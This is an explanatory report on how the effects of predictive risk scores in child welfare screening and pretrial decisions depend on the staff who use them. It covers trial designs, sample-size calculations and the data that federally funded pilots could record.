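Allegheny County and the western county look like a good pair to compare. Both use a score from 1 to 20 to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, and both tools predict removal from home. The score seems to have changed decisions more in Allegheny.

| | Allegheny County | Western county |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Call worker with a supervisor | Supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
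| Frequency | Regular job | Several sessions a month |
| Information from the caller | Worker takes the call | Team reads a write-up |
| Closing a high-scoring report | Needs a supervisor's approval | No special rule |
| Display | Thermometer, with a label for the highest scores | Category and colour |
| Growth in the gap between higher-scoring and lower-scoring reports | 24 points | 8.5 points |

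These figures cannot show whether Allegheny's workers use the score more because they see it every day. The counties differ in all five of the conditions listed, and one 15.5-point difference in outcome is not enough to separate their effects. The approval rule could account for all 15.5 points, or daily practice could add 20 points while direct contact with callers subtracts 4.5. The studies also measured the gaps differently, which may account for part of the 15.5 points.

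Adding the other places would not solve the problem, because the opening table has 12 cases and there are 12 possible explanations, seven about the workforce and five rivals. A formula with a separate effect for each explanation and a starting level would have 13 unknowns. Even if every evaluation had measured the same outcome, the formula could generally match all 12 results exactly, whether or not any of the explanations was true.

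## How to evaluate a tool whose effect depends on its users

The effect a study measures is an average over the people who used the tool, so it can change when the staff change. Nobody can yet say which workforce characteristics matter most, but evaluators can still plan for the possibility that some matter.

### One tool, two averages

Suppose that an agency divides its staff into groups. The tool's overall effect is then:

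effect = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Here *e*₁ is the tool's effect on the first group's decisions and *w*₁ is that group's share of the cases, and so on for the other groups. The shares add up to 1.

At a hypothetical hotline, seeing a high score makes senior staff 2 percentage points more likely to investigate a report and new staff 10 points more likely.

| Senior staff's share of cases | Calculation | Overall effect |
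|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 | 8.4 points |

If many senior staff leave between two evaluations, the second will find an effect about 60% larger than the first. An official might credit a software update or a training course, even though the tool is the same and each group responds to it as before.

Each user's weight in the average effect is their share of the cases. In Cheng and Chouldechova's study of Allegheny County, temporary screeners made up 49 of the 76 staff but handled only a quarter of the reports. An average that counted every screener equally would give the temporary screeners far too much weight.

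The formula can predict the effect on a different workforce only if each group's response also stays the same when the mix changes. New staff who work beside experienced colleagues may respond differently once nearly everyone is new. The gap between 2 and 10 points is also much larger than the evidence from Allegheny supports.

Comparing a tool's effects between groups takes a lot of data. If a trial splits its cases equally between two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' effects is twice the margin on the overall effect. To cut that margin in half, so that it matches the trial's margin on the overall effect, an evaluator needs four times as many cases.

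### When the trial changes the response

A group's response may also depend on how researchers run the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that most studies treat a judge's willingness to follow a tool as a fixed trait. They define responsiveness as the chance that someone follows the recommendation in a case where they would otherwise have decided differently. They then model three ways in which a trial could alter it:

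- Exposure. People who see recommendations often become more likely to follow them, because they like to decide every case in the same way. Someone who sees a score only now and then may ignore it.
- Capacity. People who see many high-risk warnings become less likely to act on each one, because they can't respond to them all.
- Trust. People who see the tool make more mistakes follow it less. This model fits bail courts poorly, since a judge who detains someone never learns whether the warning was right.

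In an invented example, hotline workers would investigate 20% of reports on their own, and the tool recommends investigating 50%. If responsiveness is 0.4, investigations rise by 40% of that 30-point gap, or 12 points. A trial that shows workers the tool on a random half of reports finds this 12-point rise. The table shows what could happen if the county then showed workers the tool on every report.

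| Formula for responsiveness | Effect in the trial | Effect on full use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: 0.2 + 0.4 × share of reports with the tool shown | 12 points | 18 points |
| Capacity: 0.5 − 0.4 × share of reports with a warning shown | 12 points | 9 points |

Under the exposure formula, responsiveness rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the capacity formula, workers see a warning on 25% of their reports during the trial and 50% afterwards, so responsiveness falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Both formulas give the same trial result, so the county can't tell from it whether responsiveness will rise or fall.

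Standard analyses of randomised trials assume that treating one case does not affect another, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). This is reasonable in most drug trials, because one patient's pill does not affect the next patient. But court cases can affect each other when the same judge decides them. Suppose two identical defendants each have a score in the file, and their judges would make the same decision without it. One judge has seen a score in every earlier case, and the other has never seen one. If past exposure to scores affects how judges decide, the defendants may get different decisions even though both had the same treatment. The effect of showing a score then depends on how often the judge sees scores in other cases, so it has no single value unless that frequency is specified.

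Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected another in Dane County and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffled the cases but kept the share with a printout at about half. The test therefore could not have detected an effect of the share itself.

To illustrate how large the problem could be, they ran simulations with the 1,891 first-year cases from Dane County. They divided the cases among two or three imaginary judges and altered the decisions according to each of their models. Redistributing the cases with a printout among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The largest changes came when one judge had all of these cases and the other had none.

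The tenfold figure describes the model, not Dane County's commissioner, because the simulations assume that responsiveness changes and can't test whether it does. They also treat the commissioner's actual decisions as what he would have done without the tool, even where he had read the printout. The PSA barely changed the total number of signature bonds, so a large multiple of its original effect may still involve few people. The results for the capacity model are unclear, because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether recommending detention more often raises or lowers the measured effect.

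The commissioner's real decisions weakly suggest that exposure matters. On days when a larger share of cases had a printout, he agreed with the PSA somewhat more often in cases with a printout (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat less often in those without (−0.18). But there were only about seven cases a day, so daily agreement rates are very noisy, and Raji and Liu call this evidence far from conclusive.

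### Randomising cases, people or offices

Researchers can choose at random which cases get a score, which people see scores or which offices adopt the tool.

Randomising cases, as in Dane County, lets evaluators compare the same person's decisions with and without a score. Differences in strictness between workers cancel out, so this design needs the fewest cases to estimate the effect on each group of staff. But the estimate applies only to people who see the tool in the same share of their cases as in the trial. What workers learn from the scores can also affect their decisions in cases without one, as may have happened in Dane County. Randomising defendants or households, as in Utah and the second Colorado county, keeps each defendant's or household's later cases in the same group but does not prevent this carryover.

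Randomising staff, as in the Swiss trial, gives some workers the tool for all their cases and others for none. This estimates the effect of having the tool all the time. However, workers with the tool can pass on what they have learned to colleagues without it, and both groups may share a supervisor who has seen the scores. The number of investigations may also be limited. If workers with the tool send more families to investigators, those without it may then have to send fewer, and the difference between the groups will exaggerate the tool's effect on the total number sent. The design is hardly practical where teams change from day to day, as in Colorado.

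Randomising offices avoids most of these problems, because colleagues, supervisors and investigators in the same office are all in the same group. It comes closest to measuring what happens when an agency adopts a tool, including the effects of training and conversations among colleagues. None of the trials in Wisconsin, Utah, Colorado or Switzerland randomised offices, and few agencies have enough offices to do so.

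The table gives rough sample sizes for an invented trial. Workers without the tool investigate half of all reports, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points.

| What researchers randomise | Cases needed | People or offices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,100 | As few as one person |
| People with 400 cases each | 65,000 | 163 people |
| Offices with 4,000 cases each | 253,000 | 63 offices |

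The larger numbers come from a standard correction. Cases decided by the same person resemble one another, so each extra case adds less information than a case from someone new. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases per person or office and *r* is the share of the variation in decisions due to differences between people or offices. The table assumes an *r* of 5% for people and 2% for offices. With 400 cases per person, the multiplier is 1 + 399 × 0.05, or about 21.

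The Swiss trial, with 283 caseworkers, would have been large enough, but Allegheny's hotline had fewer than half the staff needed for such a study over three years. Researchers can use smaller samples if they also have earlier decisions from each person or office and measure how much that person's or office's decisions change.

With enough staff, researchers can measure contamination directly. They randomly assign workers to see the score on none, half or all of their reports, and randomly choose which reports show it to workers in the half group. The table gives invented investigation rates for high-scoring reports.

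| Workers see the score on | Reports without the score | Reports with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 40% | – |
| Half of reports | 43% | 50% |
| All reports | – | 54% |

A trial that randomised only reports would measure an effect of 7 points (50 − 43), but moving from no scores to scores on every report has an effect of 14 points (54 − 40). Of the missing 7 points, 3 come from workers applying what they have learned to reports without a score, and 4 come from workers responding more strongly when they always see one. Economists have used similar designs to study help for jobseekers, and Raji and Liu recommend further work on them for risk assessment tools.

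### Tests without the real users

Field trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often test a tool's accuracy on public court data instead. The most popular dataset contains COMPAS scores and comes from the news organisation ProPublica. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why high accuracy on such data is weak evidence of a tool's value in court.

Some of the problems are in the records, which show arrests rather than crimes and missed court dates rather than attempts to flee. Surveys find that people often miss court because of work or transport. The COMPAS data count arrests over two years, including some made after the original case had closed, when the person was no longer awaiting trial. The outcomes are also subject to the selective labels problem, meaning that past decisions determine whose outcomes are observed.

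Even with flawless records, an accuracy test would not measure how people use the score, and it contains no estimate of *e* for any group of staff. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled "high-risk" had a predicted chance of rearrest between 10% and 42%, depending on the tool. Officials in Cook County, Illinois, chose to recommend detention for people with the highest PSA scores, against the tool's guidelines.

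Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use court data as a general test of new algorithms or to draw broad conclusions about criminal justice from the data. Two of them, Desmarais and Zottola, led a largely favourable review of pretrial tools' accuracy, so the group is not simply opposed to the tools. In 2025 Liu and colleagues similarly argued that evaluators should treat introducing a tool as a policy change and measure its effects on decisions and outcomes.

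Experiments with people recruited online include human decisions, but not those of judges or caseworkers. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, paid 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Each participant assessed 25 defendants, and a randomly chosen group also saw a tool's estimate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone scored 0.807.

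On average, the tool moved participants' estimates 61% of the way from their unaided estimates to its predictions. A similar calculation for Utah's judges gives about 10%, because seeing a PSA recommendation to release raised the release rate from 20.2% to 28.1%, out of a possible 100%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first measures estimates of risk and the second measures decisions, but the gap is a reason not to assume that judges respond like online workers.

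The participants had no voters or supervisors to answer to, and half of them finished within 12 minutes. They saw only the five facts the tool used, plus race and gender, so they had little chance to improve on its estimate.

When the tool's estimate was higher than the one people made unaided, it influenced participants about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen say further research is needed to establish whether judges respond the same way. In Kentucky, Albright traced most of the racial gap to differences between judges who served different populations, which an experiment of this kind could not have revealed.

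Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested five ways of presenting a tool against having no tool, with 1,156 participants judging pretrial cases and 732 judging loans. People predicted best when they gave their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the tool's. But when caseworkers in Douglas County discussed a report before looking at the score, they almost never changed their minds. The online participants earned more for accurate predictions and had no colleagues to persuade. Experiments like these are a cheap way for an agency to choose which displays to try, but it can't use them to predict how its staff will respond.

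### A good tool in poor hands

A developer could fairly complain that evaluators in a field trial judge the tool by other people's behaviour. If staff ignore accurate scores, the trial will show no effect, and a county may abandon a tool that would have protected children if staff had used it. The Swiss trial had this problem.

The developer is right that such a result doesn't show the tool is bad. But the developer wants to know how good decisions would be if people followed the scores, while the county wants to know what will change if it gives the scores to its current staff. A three-way comparison like the one in Dane County addresses both questions.

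Two hypothetical counties buy the same tool. In each county, staff make 100 errors per 1,000 cases without the tool, and the tool alone would make 70. With the tool, staff in the first county make 98 errors and staff in the second make 75. The tool is equally accurate in both counties, but it prevents 2 errors per 1,000 cases in the first and 25 in the second. Before renewing the contract, the first county has good reason to find out why its staff don't use the scores. More training or a different display might help.

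Developers can also blame users to excuse a bad tool. An override can be the right decision, as it was when Allegheny's screeners overrode scores that were wrong. If a developer blames the staff after every failed trial, no evidence could count against the tool. To avoid this, developers could state before a trial what training and working conditions their tool needs. If the agency provides them and decisions still don't improve, the developer can't reasonably blame the staff.

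### What to record about staff

A new round of US pilots could provide much of the missing information about staff. According to the Administration for Children and Families' official notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the federal government expected to give ten state, territorial or tribal agencies $400,000 to $600,000 each over three years, starting on 30 September 2026, to develop and test predictive tools, for example at hotlines. The government wants other places to be able to copy the results and, according to the agency's *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, hopes to extend uses tested in counties to whole states. Expanding from a county to a state changes the mix of people who use a tool, so the county's average result could be misleading for the state.

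The Administration for Children and Families warns in the notice that professional judgment alone is prone to error, particularly where turnover is high and caseloads are large. Applicants must explain how they will set risk thresholds and allow for overrides. But they don't have to record the experience or turnover of the staff who use the tool, or compare their results with those of staff without the tool. The evaluation plan is worth 10 of the 120 points, the same as a bonus for joining a federal foster care initiative.

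For each decision, a useful evaluation would record the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for the worker, with role and time in the job | Estimating the effect for each group of staff |
| Time spent working with the tool | Separating experience of the job from experience of the score |
| The supervisor and any team members | Checking whether colleagues or supervisors explain a difference |
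| The worker's open cases that day | Separating workload from experience |
| The score, the tool's version, and whether the worker opened it | Telling a tool that staff ignore from one they never see |
| The worker's own view before seeing the score, for a random sample of cases | Measuring how often the score changes a view |
| The decision and the reason for any override | Distinguishing disagreement about risk from a different aim |

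Recipients have to report to the government twice a year, and could also include how many staff joined and left, what training staff had and what share of cases each group of staff handled. A single agency may have too few staff to compare groups, but researchers could combine the data if all ten agencies used the same format. States with several local offices could also introduce the tool one office at a time, in random order, and compare the offices using it with those still waiting.

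With these records, a state where new staff handle 80% of reports could learn that the effect at the invented hotline was 10 points for new staff and 2 points for other staff, and expect an effect of about 8.4 points. If the hotline had published only its average of 5.2, the state would underestimate the effect. The government could still ask for the records, because under the grant terms it reviews and approves each agency's plans before work begins.
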